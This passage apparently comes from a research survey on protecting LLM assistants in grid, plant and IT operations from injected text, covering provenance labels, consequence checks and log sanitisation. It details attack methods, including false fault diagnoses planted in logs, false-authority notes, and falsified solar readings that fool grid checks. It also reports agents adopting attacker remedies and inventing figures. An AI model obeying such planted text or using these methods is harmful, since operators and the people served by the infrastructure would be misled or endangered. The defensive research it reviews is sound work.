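|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four areas, about 8 percentage points more than labels and checks alone and 34 points fewer than the undefended assistant. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over labels and checks alone grew to 16 points. Current models would probably use the variables even better.

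A better model cannot prevent the remaining task failures. Many banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file lowers the level of the conversation, and the policy then blocks the payment, as intended. By the researchers' count, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks require the assistant to see the data before it can choose its actions, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A work order is also a file containing instructions, so plant work may well resemble the banking tasks more than the office ones.

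The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on nearly ideal labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field with the wrong label. They also left out attacks that altered text without changing the assistant's actions, although a misleading summary could do harm in a control room.

FIDES did much worse in another team's test. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence with FIDES and others on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks. In the worst attack group for each of three models, attacks succeeded 24% to 40% of the time against FIDES, compared with 5% to 19% with no defence. FIDES's protection depends on the labels and policies that someone writes for each setting, so the poor results may be due to how the rival team configured it. An operating company would also have to configure it for tools that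 FIDES's designers never saw.

### Someone must assign the first label

Propagated labels can only be as reliable as the initial labels. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of initial labels the trusted base of the approach, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. These systems generally trust whatever the user enters, including pasted text, as does Willison's two-model design.

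Software can infer some labels. For instance, a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, and signed messages from field devices could authenticate measurements. Other labels rest on convention. The prototype that Microsoft built with GitHub treats files from public code repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. A plant that followed this example would trust everything in its own maintenance system, including a work order that someone had tampered with there.

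Developers can also forget a label. Microsoft released FIDES in 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building assistants. FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) and asks developers whether "untrusted" would be a better default. A control room may draw on hundreds of data sources, and if a developer forgot to label an untrusted one, the assistant would keep privileges it should have lost, with no error message.

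Even one record can be hard to label. An alarm entry may hold a measured value, a device name and a comment typed by a technician. If the whole entry has a single label, either the comment is treated as trusted or the measurement is treated as untrusted. Labelling each field separately solves this, but developers then have more labelling decisions to get right.

Approving a tool when the company installs it does not always remove the need for runtime checks. Li and colleagues consider an add-on whose code always sends an email, while a plain-language description tells the model what to write. With the same code, one version of the description provides a harmless template and another makes the model include a password. They prove that if a review method reaches the same judgment on a safe version and a leaking one, a reviewer who must never approve a leak has to keep the runtime checks for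 both. The result does not apply to a review that can tell the versions apart, but changes in the meaning of a plain-language description can be easy to miss.

### Influence that leaves no copy

A note can change an assistant's action without any of its words appearing in that action. For example, a note that one pump is under repair might lead the assistant to start another. A search for copied text would miss this influence. FIDES catches it within a conversation if the main model has read the note, because FIDES then treats everything the model produces as untrusted.

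FIDES still lets information escape through the choice of action. Its formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows of data. It requires that if two initial states contain the same public data, applying the steps the assistant carried out to each state must leave both with the same public data. This does not cover what an observer learns from seeing which steps the assistant chose. For example, a supplier who receives an order for a replacement bearing can guess that a machine has failed. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover this, but it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret.

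Influence can also pass from one session to another. An assistant may save a contractor's claim on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday. If the system keeps labels only for the current session, by then it will have no record of where the claim came from.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool built to find both kinds of influence. It audits finished runs and does not block actions. It links sources, stored memories and consequential actions in a graph, and saves the labels with the memories. For each action, it first searches for copied or reworded content from the source. If it finds none, it prompts an LLM to judge whether the assistant would have done the same had the source returned something neutral. This judgement is untested, because NeuroTaint does not rerun the assistant with the neutral content.

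The team wrote a benchmark of 400 scenarios, 200 of which contain a real flow from an untrusted source to an action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was 187/203 = 0.921. Its recall, the share of real flows it found, was 187/200 = 0.935. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. NeuroTaint's F1 was 0.928. FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522.

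FIDES is designed to block actions that untrusted data might have influenced, but the benchmark in this comparison scores tools on recognising when that influence actually occurred. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have given an F1 of 0.667, higher than that of FIDES, but would have been useless to an investigator. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks. This looks more like a problem with the set-up than with the method, but excluding those four raises its F1 only to about 0.58.

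The two systems scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks of unsafe actions. NeuroTaint is better at distinguishing actual from possible influence. This would help an investigator identify which of many notes led to a bad recommendation, but too late to prevent the action.

Such an investigation also needs a record that the attacker could not alter. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what LLM agents do and why. It finds little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering, and none of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain from source to outcome.

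### When labels spread too far

Propagation can lower a conversation's trust level but never raise it. An assistant that reads one contractor's note at the start of a shift could remain barred from important actions until the shift ends. An early scheme for confidential files had a similar problem. If someone writing a secret report looked up a word in a shared dictionary, the dictionary became secret too. In the released version of FIDES, once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the item. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed estimating which messages affected an answer and generating the answer again from those alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label, but the protection then depends on the estimate.

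Li and colleagues measured how much the spread of labels can reduce task completion. PACE keeps a graph of where each value came from and can block an unsafe call if a path leads to it from untrusted or protected data. When tested alone, this check cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo tasks from 37.4% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the assistant completed none.

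PACE's other check compares each action with what the user asked for. It turns the request into a permission that limits the purpose, the resources, the values and the budget, and nothing the model reads or writes can widen that permission. On AgentDojo, this check alone also reduced the attack success rate to zero, and the assistant still completed 64.6% of the tasks, far more than with the provenance check alone.

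The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested lets the permission check restore a call that the provenance check would block. Across eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended assistant. In the smaller test of its parts, however, task completion on AgentDyn fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. An automated search for attacks against PACE failed on all 30 targets, but succeeded on 21 when there was no defence.

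The proof that PACE cuts off untrusted influence covers a strict version that never restores a blocked call, but all the experiments used a looser version that can. PACE's tracing recognises a protected value in several encodings but misses it if the model paraphrases it, translates it or splits it up.

A permission works best when the operator's request is specific. If the operator asks the assistant to prepare switching for branch 12, a work order that names branch 21 cannot change the target. But if the operator only says to carry out the work order, the request contains no branch number to check the work order against.

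### Origin and truth

A correct label identifies the source of a value but doesn't guarantee that the value is right. The digital twin at Texas A&M was part of the facility's own software, and its heating prediction was still too high. An authentic thermocouple can send wrong temperatures because it has drifted out of calibration or because an attacker has heated it. Conversely, an untrusted contractor may have written the only accurate report of a leak.

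Trusted information does not guarantee a sound decision. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the assistant to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted payment descriptions and showed GPT-4o the trusted amounts and dates. The model decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without opening the description, which might have explained the payment. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

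Wang and colleagues distinguish between information that influences a decision and information that supports it. A false item in an assistant's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Provenance tracking records influence, but judging support requires other evidence, which a record of origins can help an operator choose. If a pressure reading and a digital twin's prediction both depend on the same transmitter, their agreement does not show that the reading is correct. The record would show the shared source, so the operator would know to check a different instrument.

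## Simulated grid tests of output validation

Structured output validation examines the action an assistant proposes, because a record of where information came from cannot show whether that action is safe. How much validation protects depends on what the program checks. In one simulated power grid, checking the format of commands stopped no unsafe ones, while calculating their physical effects stopped them all, as long as the calculation used correct data.

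### Four levels of checking

Suppose an assistant proposes opening branch 12 of a grid. A format check confirms that the command has an action and a branch number in the right fields. A permitted-values check confirms that branch 12 exists and that the assistant may propose opening branches. A permission check confirms that someone with the authority to open the branch has agreed. A consequence check calculates how opening it would affect the rest of the grid.

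Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested the first three levels by switching protections off one at a time. Their assistant answers questions about a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. The LLM can only choose among nine listed tools and fill in their inputs, and ordinary software checks every call. Four open-weight models completed 1,416 runs with all the protections on, and none ran an unlisted tool or skipped a required approval. Switching off the format check let 18 of 36 malformed requests run. Switching off the approval step let all 45 requests that needed approval run without it. Switching off the list of tools let all nine attempts to use an unlisted tool get past the checks, although the attempts then failed because the tools did not exist.

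Ordinary software can therefore enforce such rules reliably, whichever model is used. But the tools that needed approval only started a simulation or a forecast, and the test program stood in for the operator and approved every request it received. In three runs, the model wrongly proposed a study of one line outage when the user had asked for a study of two, although the approval step worked correctly each time.

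A command can also pass all three levels and still do harm. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of LLM operators for a simulated chemical process, notes that a command may name a real controller and stay within its permitted range but worsen the process or hasten an emergency shutdown. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks against the plant's structure, such as whether the named valves exist, from checks that copy the plant's state into a simulation and run it forward. Only the simulation can show that a valid command would take too long to make the plant safe, or that any improvement would not last.

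### Free text inside a valid format

A fixed format does not stop injected instructions if one of its fields accepts free text. Suppose a model that reads logs must return an equipment number, a severity from 1 to 5 and a comment. Text that an attacker planted in the log can end up in the comment, and the record will still pass the format check. A second model that uses the record to plan a repair would then read the attacker's text.

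OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed formats between the steps of a workflow for this reason, but warns that structured outputs and isolation reduce the risk without fully removing it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, use a stricter rule. Their quarantined model may pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the designer has vetted. None of these can hold a sentence, but a long list of them could encode text, so they also limit the length of any list.

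They tested the rule on three assistants, using one fixed attack text for each:

| Assistant | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Software repair | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The restriction did not reduce performance when a few values could carry the necessary information, such as the times when someone was free to meet. It reduced performance far more in software repair, where the model fixing the fault received the fault's category and likely location but not the report describing it. Maintenance notes probably resemble fault reports more than calendars. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a workable format for the repair assistant.

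The values that get through may still be false, and Jacob and colleagues do not aim to stop this kind of deception.

### How TwinGridShield decides

TwinGridShield, which Rafy published in August 2026, checks the consequences of an LLM's commands before they reach the controls of a power grid. The LLM has no credentials for the equipment and can only propose one of the four commands that Rafy's format allows. A program checks the format of each proposal, then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state.

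The program predicts the result using DC power flow, a simplified calculation of how power divides among the branches. It starts with *p*, the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus (a point where branches, generators and loads meet). It solves *p* = *A*ᵀ*BAθ* for the voltage angles *θ*, then calculates the branch flows as *f* = *BAθ*. The matrix *A* records which buses each branch connects, and *B* records how readily each branch carries power.

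The release rule can be written as

*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if command *a* has a valid format and the predicted state *F*(*x*, *a*) is in the safe set *S*, and 0 otherwise,

where *x* is the grid's current state. A state belongs to *S* if the grid is still connected, every branch and generator is within its limits, and the load cut off does not exceed set budgets, including one for critical customers. The program releases a command only if *G* = 1. Otherwise it does nothing, lists the limits that the command would break and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

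Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside *S*, under three assumptions:

1. Every request to the equipment passes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. The model exactly predicts the quantities used to define *S*.

The guarantee holds because the program releases a command only if the predicted state is safe, the predicted state matches the real one under the third assumption, and the other two assumptions prevent commands from bypassing the check. Engineers can satisfy the first two with access controls. The third is an idealisation, because real measurements contain errors and DC power flow ignores voltage levels. The guarantee also covers only the limits in *S*, so the check will allow a needless switching operation from a tampered work order if the operation is harmless to the grid.

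### A thousand simulated commands

Rafy tested the check on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small model with five generators and 20 branches. The test had 1,000 trials with randomly varied loads, and half of the trials represented an attack. The model has no branch ratings tight enough for the test, so Rafy set each rating at 1.35 times the branch's normal flow, with a minimum of 25 MW.

A random program replaced the LLM. It had an 84% probability of choosing an unsafe command in attacked trials and a 6% probability in the others, and it picked unsafe commands from the eight most harmful available. Four policies then checked the same 1,000 commands. The figures for trials without an attack can be calculated from Rafy's overall rates.

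| Policy | Unsafe releases in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe releases in 500 trials without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 421 | 40 |
| Format validation | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| Consequence check | 0 | 0 |

The text filter looked for visible signs of injection, which were present in only two of the four kinds of attack that Rafy modelled. It missed disguised instructions and instructions planted in a retrieved procedure. It also missed all 40 unsafe commands in the trials without an attack, because there was no suspicious text to find. The consequence check stopped these too, so it could protect against a model's ordinary mistakes as well as attackers.

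Of the 461 commands that the check rejected, 231 would have opened a branch, 165 would have changed a generator's output and 65 would have cut off load. The check rejected 330 of the commands because of an overloaded branch, and 66 would have split the grid. It blocked no safe commands, and 95% of checks took less than half a millisecond. For the attacked trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate at which it released unsafe commands is 0 to 0.76%.

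These numbers don't measure how easily an attacker can manipulate an LLM, because the tests didn't use one. The 421 unsafe proposals reflect the 84% rate that Rafy chose. Rafy also determined the result of the comparison with format validation by building every unsafe command to pass the format check. A manipulated model might sometimes produce a malformed command, which format validation would stop.

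The zero for the consequence check needs the most careful interpretation because Rafy used the same grid model, measurements and limits to label commands as unsafe and to decide which to release. The check could therefore hardly disagree with the labels, which also explains the absence of false blocks. As Rafy acknowledges, the result verifies that the program follows its own rule. The confidence interval allows for chance in the choice of trials, but not for the possibility that the model misrepresents the grid.

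### When the grid differs from the model

Rafy's second experiment is more informative because it does not assume a perfect model. The check kept its original data, but the outcome was judged on a grid with different loads or ratings. In one version, the real load at each bus differed from the measured load by a random amount up to a set percentage. In the other, every branch's real rating was lower than the modelled rating by that percentage.

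| Size of error | Unsafe actions accepted with load errors | Unsafe actions accepted with overstated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Random load errors partly cancel out, since one bus may draw more power than measured while its neighbour draws less. Overstated branch ratings all make the check too permissive. If a branch is rated at 100 MW in the model but can carry only 80 MW, the check will accept a command that puts 90 MW through it.

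The experiment excluded trials where the altered grid was unsafe before the command. At the 20% level, this removed 46 of 1,000 trials with load errors and 159 with overstated ratings. The exclusion makes sense for measuring the effect of commands, but in practice the operator's data in these cases would show a safe grid while a line was overloaded.

Wider safety margins would catch more unsafe actions but also block more safe ones, and Rafy regards the margin's width as a choice for the grid's operator. The experiment did not test other errors, such as an outdated record of which branches are connected. It also tested commands one at a time, so it cannot show what happens when an attacker spreads the harm over several commands. Its load errors were random, whereas an attacker who can falsify measurements would choose the most damaging ones.

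### A water-treatment controller

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed output format with a consequence check for a water tank. It uses recorded data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, an experimental plant for security research. Google's forecasting model TimesFM predicts the tank's level over the next 24 time steps. If the predicted peak is above 1,000 mm, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google LLM from 2025, proposes three ways to drain the tank. Each must state a drain rate of no more than 60 mm per step and a duration of 5 to 50 steps.

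The program then estimates the effect of each proposal by adjusting the forecast:

*ŷ*′ₜ = *ŷ*ₜ + *μ* × min(*t* + 1, *δ*).

Here *ŷ*ₜ is the original forecast at step *t*, *μ* is the drain rate (a negative number) and *δ* is the duration. For example, draining at 40 mm per step for ten steps lowers the rest of the forecast by 400 mm. The program picks the proposal with the lowest predicted peak, or does nothing if none improves on the original forecast.

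The researchers ran 15 trials in which they disturbed the level readings without injecting any text. The controller acted in eight and brought the predicted peak below 1,000 mm in five. The program rejected 16 of the LLM's 24 proposals. It chose the best of three proposals in each of the eight trials, so it would have rejected 16 even if all 24 had been sound. Gopali and colleagues report that the LLM sometimes proposed adding water to an overfull tank and that the program never carried out an invalid action, but they do not say how many of the rejected proposals were unsafe.

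The trials also have the same weakness as Rafy's main experiment. The trials counted an overflow as prevented if the adjusted forecast stayed below the limit, so the formula that selected the action also scored it. They did not separately simulate the plant to check how the water would have responded.

Validation can also miss a command based on a false sensor reading. Gopali and colleagues describe two of their three kinds of disturbance as sensor faults: gradual drift and random noise. In three of these trials the controller ordered a drain, and two of the three counted as successes. If the reading had risen but the actual level had not, the controller would have drained a tank that did not need it. The command had a valid format, and the forecast, which started from the false reading, predicted that it would help.

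### Evidence that the attacker cannot change

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) responded to TwinGridShield by testing this weakness. The simulated local distribution grid has 123 buses and 26 solar installations. Exporting more solar power raises the voltage nearby, which must stay within 5% of its nominal value. An assistant receives requests to lift limits on solar output, and a consequence check predicts the resulting voltages. Unlike Rafy, Xia kept the true grid separate from the operator's model, so the check could be wrong.

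The operator's software estimates the state of the whole grid from a limited number of measurements and looks for readings that are inconsistent with the rest. Xia's simulated attacker controls the data that the solar installations report through their vendors' online services, and chooses false values that are consistent with each other. Few other instruments measure the same points, so the software is unlikely to flag these values.

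The check would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests without an attack, but it approved 95% of them when given the false data. Collecting the readings from the solar installations again barely helped, because the attacker could repeat the same false values. A safety margin of 1% cut unsafe approvals to 22%, but it also rejected every safe request. Xia deliberately placed all the requests close to the voltage limit, which makes this a hard test.

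Xia's remedy takes readings from the four smart meters where the program expects the largest voltage rise. The attacker cannot alter these readings. The program adds the predicted rise to each reading and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit. It then tries part of the change and compares the actual effect with the prediction. This reduced unsafe approvals to 3.1%, but the share of safe requests rejected rose from 3% to 22%.

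The separate meter readings worked best when the program checked the limit directly against them, so that they could override the existing estimate. When the program only added them to its calculation of the estimate, the false data still dominated the result. With both methods tuned to reject similar numbers of safe requests, the direct check let through 8.4% of unsafe requests, while adding the readings to the estimate let through 31.9%.

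Even then, part of the check depended on the attacker's data. The program used the solar installations' reported output to predict the voltage rise, and false data designed to exploit this got 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia then based the prediction on the limits the operator had set, and attacks aimed at the improved check succeeded 20% of the time. Meters also do not help much with errors in the operator's own records. When the records placed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the improved check still approved 12% of unsafe requests because it used the same records to interpret the meter readings.

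Xia also had three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. The models could choose whether to read the meters, and usually did. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit. Xia then added a note to the data stating that verification was unnecessary. Of 29 unsafe requests given to each model, Haiku then approved two, Sonnet one and Opus none. Xia's meter-based check would have blocked all three approved requests. Good models may look for independent evidence without being told to, but one injected sentence can stop them, while it has no effect on a check that runs outside the model.

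### Checking the numbers in advice

Operators act on the figures an advisory assistant provides, even though it gives no commands to check. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) therefore recommends a separate check that every number the assistant reports comes from a tool's output, in addition to checks on physical limits.

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant, also called Grid-Mind, for studying whether a grid can accept a new power plant or a large new customer. During development, someone asked how much load one bus of a 118-bus test grid could take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, answered about 127 MW without running any calculation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. The error occurred without an attack, and a format check would have missed it because 127 MW is a well-formed number in the right unit.

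Shamseldein added three protections. The standing instructions forbid the model to state figures for particular equipment unless a tool produced them. Ordinary software recognises questions about capacity and sends them to a search tool, bypassing the LLM. The tool simulates a connection, then tries a larger or smaller one depending on the result, until it has narrowed the limit to within 1 MW. Finally, a program scans each answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no analysis tool has run during that turn, it adds a warning.

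This last check works on the whole turn and does not trace each number. If the model ran a voltage calculation and then invented a capacity, the calculation would count as support for the entire answer and no warning would appear. The program can also miss a figure that the model phrases in an unexpected way. When it finds a problem, it leaves the number in place and relies on the operator to heed the warning.

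The published test shows little about how well the protections work. Shamseldein asked each of two DeepSeek models eight capacity questions, with and without the search routing and the final scan. Both models used the search tool every time and invented no numbers either way, so the protections had nothing to correct.

Mylonas and colleagues built a stricter version for the Greek grid assistant. Each result from a tool gets an identifier, and the model must write that identifier in place of the number. Software then fills in the value with its unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results instead. In one set of runs, every number in the 199 answers came from a tool's results or the request itself. When the researchers gave the same model the tools without these controls, 166 of 273 answers contained at least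 one unsupported number.

Tracing a number to its source does not guarantee that it answers the question. In 11 of 310 runs, the assistant retrieved the wrong data or used the wrong date, hour or number of records. In one case it reported a forecast of electricity generation when the user had asked about demand. The figures were genuine and passed the check. The model also still writes the text around the figures, so an injected instruction could make it describe a worrying value as normal without changing the value. Each answer names the source and time of its figures, so an attentive operator could notice a mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether operators do so in a simulated control room.

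## Experiments with attacker-written text in logs

Anyone who can cause an error in a computer system may be able to insert text into the logs that an LLM assistant reads. In experiments, this text misled assistants far more often when it gave a false explanation of a fault than when it gave a direct order. In one study, removing outsiders' text before the model read it stopped every attack. In other studies, many attacks succeeded even though the text was marked as untrusted. Removal loses little useful information when a fault lies inside the system, but a security analyst often needs the removed text.

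### How outsiders' words enter a log

When a login fails, the system usually logs the username the person typed, because staff may need it to find out what went wrong. When a visitor requests a web page that does not exist, the server logs the page's address and often the browser's description of itself. These log entries are genuine, with the correct time and error code, but the visitor controls the text of the username, address and browser description.

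Good logging practice increases exposure to attacker-written text. Pasquini and colleagues point out that well-designed applications record errors in detail, including the input that caused them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a study of automated intrusion investigation, describes the same problem in cloud services, where outsiders choose the file names and other details in their requests. The provider is right to record these faithfully, but every program that reads the log then receives them. Because the organisation's own server writes the entry, only provenance labels on the separate fields would show which parts came from an outsider.

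Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that attackers could use text in logs to manipulate Gemini Cloud Assist, a commercial Google assistant for managing cloud systems. According to SecurityWeek, an outsider could place the text there by sending the target organisation a request. Google has since fixed the flaw.

### False diagnoses in computer operations

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that investigate faults in online services. The agents could read logs, metrics and traces, run commands and submit a fix. The researchers used two designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Flash, which also supervises its own workflow and takes past failures into account. They ran each on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The services were test versions of a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system.

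The simulated attacker had no password and no inside knowledge of the service or the agent. An automated tool sent faulty requests through the public interface so that the attacker's text would appear in the error records. The attacker wanted the agent to propose one of three harmful remedies: adding an untrusted source of software, returning to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting.

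The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 180 trials, and the agent proposed the attacker's remedy in 90% of them. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o, while the design of the agent made little difference. The most resistant pairing of agent and model, Flash with GPT-4.1, still proposed the attacker's remedy 82.2% of the time. Attacks on the hotel system succeeded least often, at 82%, because the attacker could write only into the logged request URLs, where encoding garbled the text.

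The text that worked gave a plausible cause for the errors and a matching remedy, and contained no instruction to abandon the task. The agent was looking for both, so it accepted them, although an error record has no legitimate reason to contain repair advice. In one run, the agent also added the exact version of the server software to its proposal, having looked it up itself. This true detail might well make the proposal more convincing to an engineer reviewing it.

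Direct orders did much worse, failing in every run. Pasquini and colleagues collected ten standard injections from public sources and tried each one three times on the social network, using ReAct with GPT-4o, the easiest combination to attack. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text and investigated the errors. The researchers think the injections probably failed because developers have trained modern models to resist the classic forms.

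A false diagnosis has fewer features that a model with that training would recognise, as does the disguised data in Choi and colleagues' office tasks. Even a model that treats the diagnosis purely as data may still accept it as true.

Injection detectors did not help much either. The team ran three on every line the agents read. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15%. None of them flagged a harmless line, so the defenders would have had no warning that the detectors were missing attacks.

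The experiment probably favoured the attacker because the services had no real fault. The agent was investigating errors that the attacker had caused, so there was no genuine fault for it to find instead of accepting the planted explanation. If there were a real fault and good evidence for it, an agent might rely less on the planted text. The 90% also counts proposals, some of which an engineer might reject.

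In a smaller test, Flash with GPT-4.1 looked for anomalies on a schedule, with no alert to start the investigation or point it towards the errors. The attacks still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

### Removing the outsider's words

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence, AIOpsShield, that keeps outsiders' text from reaching the agent. It relies on the regular structure of telemetry. A service produces a limited range of log messages, most of which combine fixed wording with a few variable fields. The defence works as follows:

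1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the search part of the attack tool with a harmless, unique marker in place of the attacker's text.
2. Software searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can fill.
3. For each kind of entry with such a field, an LLM writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts and gives each part a label. Software tests the template and returns it to the LLM for correction if it fails. Entries with a strict format need no LLM for this separation, because ordinary software can derive it.
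4. During operation, software compares new telemetry with the templates and replaces each outsider's value with a neutral name, such as "User#12".

The same value always receives the same name, so an agent can see that one user had forty failed logins without reading what that user typed. Staff can still read the original log. An attacker cannot influence the templates, because the LLM writes them before any outsider's text enters the system.

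The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the shop. The team then repeated the attacks, and none succeeded.

This result was almost certain in advance, because the defence finds vulnerable fields with the same software that the attack uses to fill them. A field that the software cannot reach would be missing from both the templates and the test. The researchers also did not redesign the attacks to get around the defence. They argue that defenders have an advantage in finding these fields because they can read the source code and add anything the automatic search missed. This is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

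The researchers measured utility separately, with no attack. Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 fault-finding tasks three times each, both with and without AIOpsShield. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The test could only have revealed a fairly large loss of performance. The agent failed five of the tasks every time, with or without the defence, so those 15 pairs of runs could not show any harm from it. All 12 tasks also involved either a misconfigured network port or an unregistered database user, and nothing a customer typed would help explain either fault. The defence might do more harm in a booking system that crashes whenever a guest's name contains an apostrophe, because the agent would see "User#12" instead of the name in the log.

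Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can fail if the search misses a field, a log entry lacks the regular structure that templates need, or a template does not recognise some input. They therefore recommend checking the templates by hand. AIOpsShield also does not stop attacks that reach the agent by other routes, such as a malicious installed tool. A software update that changes the wording of log messages would presumably require new templates.

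The method does not fit much of what an operator assistant reads. A maintenance ticket, for example, is mostly free text, which the assistant has to read to be useful.

### Marking, filtering and fixed answers

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, from May 2026, tests defences that leave most of the outsider's text in place. Its security assistant uses gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label events, summarise them and recommend responses. The researchers generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded an attack on the network. In each of those 120, they added text addressed to the model to one field that an outsider controls.

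The planted text took four forms: a direct order, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the log's own structure, and an order disguised as encoded data. The team tried each form with four kinds of prompt. The plain prompt joined the fields together. The delimited prompt added tags around each field and a warning that the contents were untrusted. The filtered prompt also had suspicious phrases removed. The last kind used the tags without the filter and limited the answer to a few fixed choices. With the three tasks, this made 48 combinations.

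The table gives the average attack success rate across the four forms of planted text, with the rate for the most successful form in brackets.

| Prompt | Labelling | Summary | Recommendation | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21% (68%) | 38% (96%) | 21% (39%) | 26.6% |
| Delimited | 8% (17%) | 31% (75%) | 13% (37%) | 17.3% |
| Delimited and filtered | 11% (22%) | 19% (35%) | 9% (21%) | 13.2% |
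| Delimited with fixed answers | 12% (33%) | 16% (38%) | 8% (20%) | 11.8% |

The averages make the assistant look safer than it was, because two of the four forms hardly worked. The disguised orders never succeeded, and the direct orders never changed a label, whatever the prompt. An attacker would choose false authority or imitated structure, for which the average was 50.5% with the plain prompt, 33.2% with delimiters, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with fixed answers. Fixed answers did slightly better than filtering in the overall average only because of attacks that posed little danger.

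Limiting the model to fixed answers guaranteed a valid format, but the answers were often wrong. The clearest example is false authority in the labelling task, which made the model label 15% of malicious events as harmless with delimiters alone and 33% when the researchers also limited it to fixed answers. Each test had 120 malicious entries, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that restricting the choices increases the effect of the model's deference to the false authority, but they did not test this. Fixed answers did help against imitated structure in recommendations, reducing its success rate from 37% to 10%.

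Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. With the plain prompt, imitated structure led to 96% of the summaries leaving out the attack, playing it down or concluding that nobody needed to act. None labelled the event as harmless, so a monitoring program that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

The study's tables give no results for the 80 harmless entries, so they do not show whether any prompt caused more false alarms. They also do not show how often the model made mistakes on malicious entries with no planted text, so some of the failures in summaries may have had nothing to do with the attack.

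The team also wrote a program that imitated an LLM analyst, based on earlier published results. It predicted that direct orders would change 92% of the labels with the plain prompt, but they changed none with the real model. Attacks that worked on earlier models are thus a poor guide to what works now, and a defence tested only against direct orders may look much more effective than it is.

### The same pattern in network operations

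False authority was also the more dangerous attack in a test of agents that can act. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open-weight models network-management tasks. The models read tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages, then chose one of six simulated tools, the most dangerous of which changed the network's configuration. Half of the 80 attack scenarios contained blunt orders, and the other half contained fake approvals, emergencies or supplier instructions. Ten more scenarios contained a genuine, approved change that the agent was supposed to make.

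| Defence | Unsafe actions after blunt orders | Unsafe actions after false authority | Approved changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
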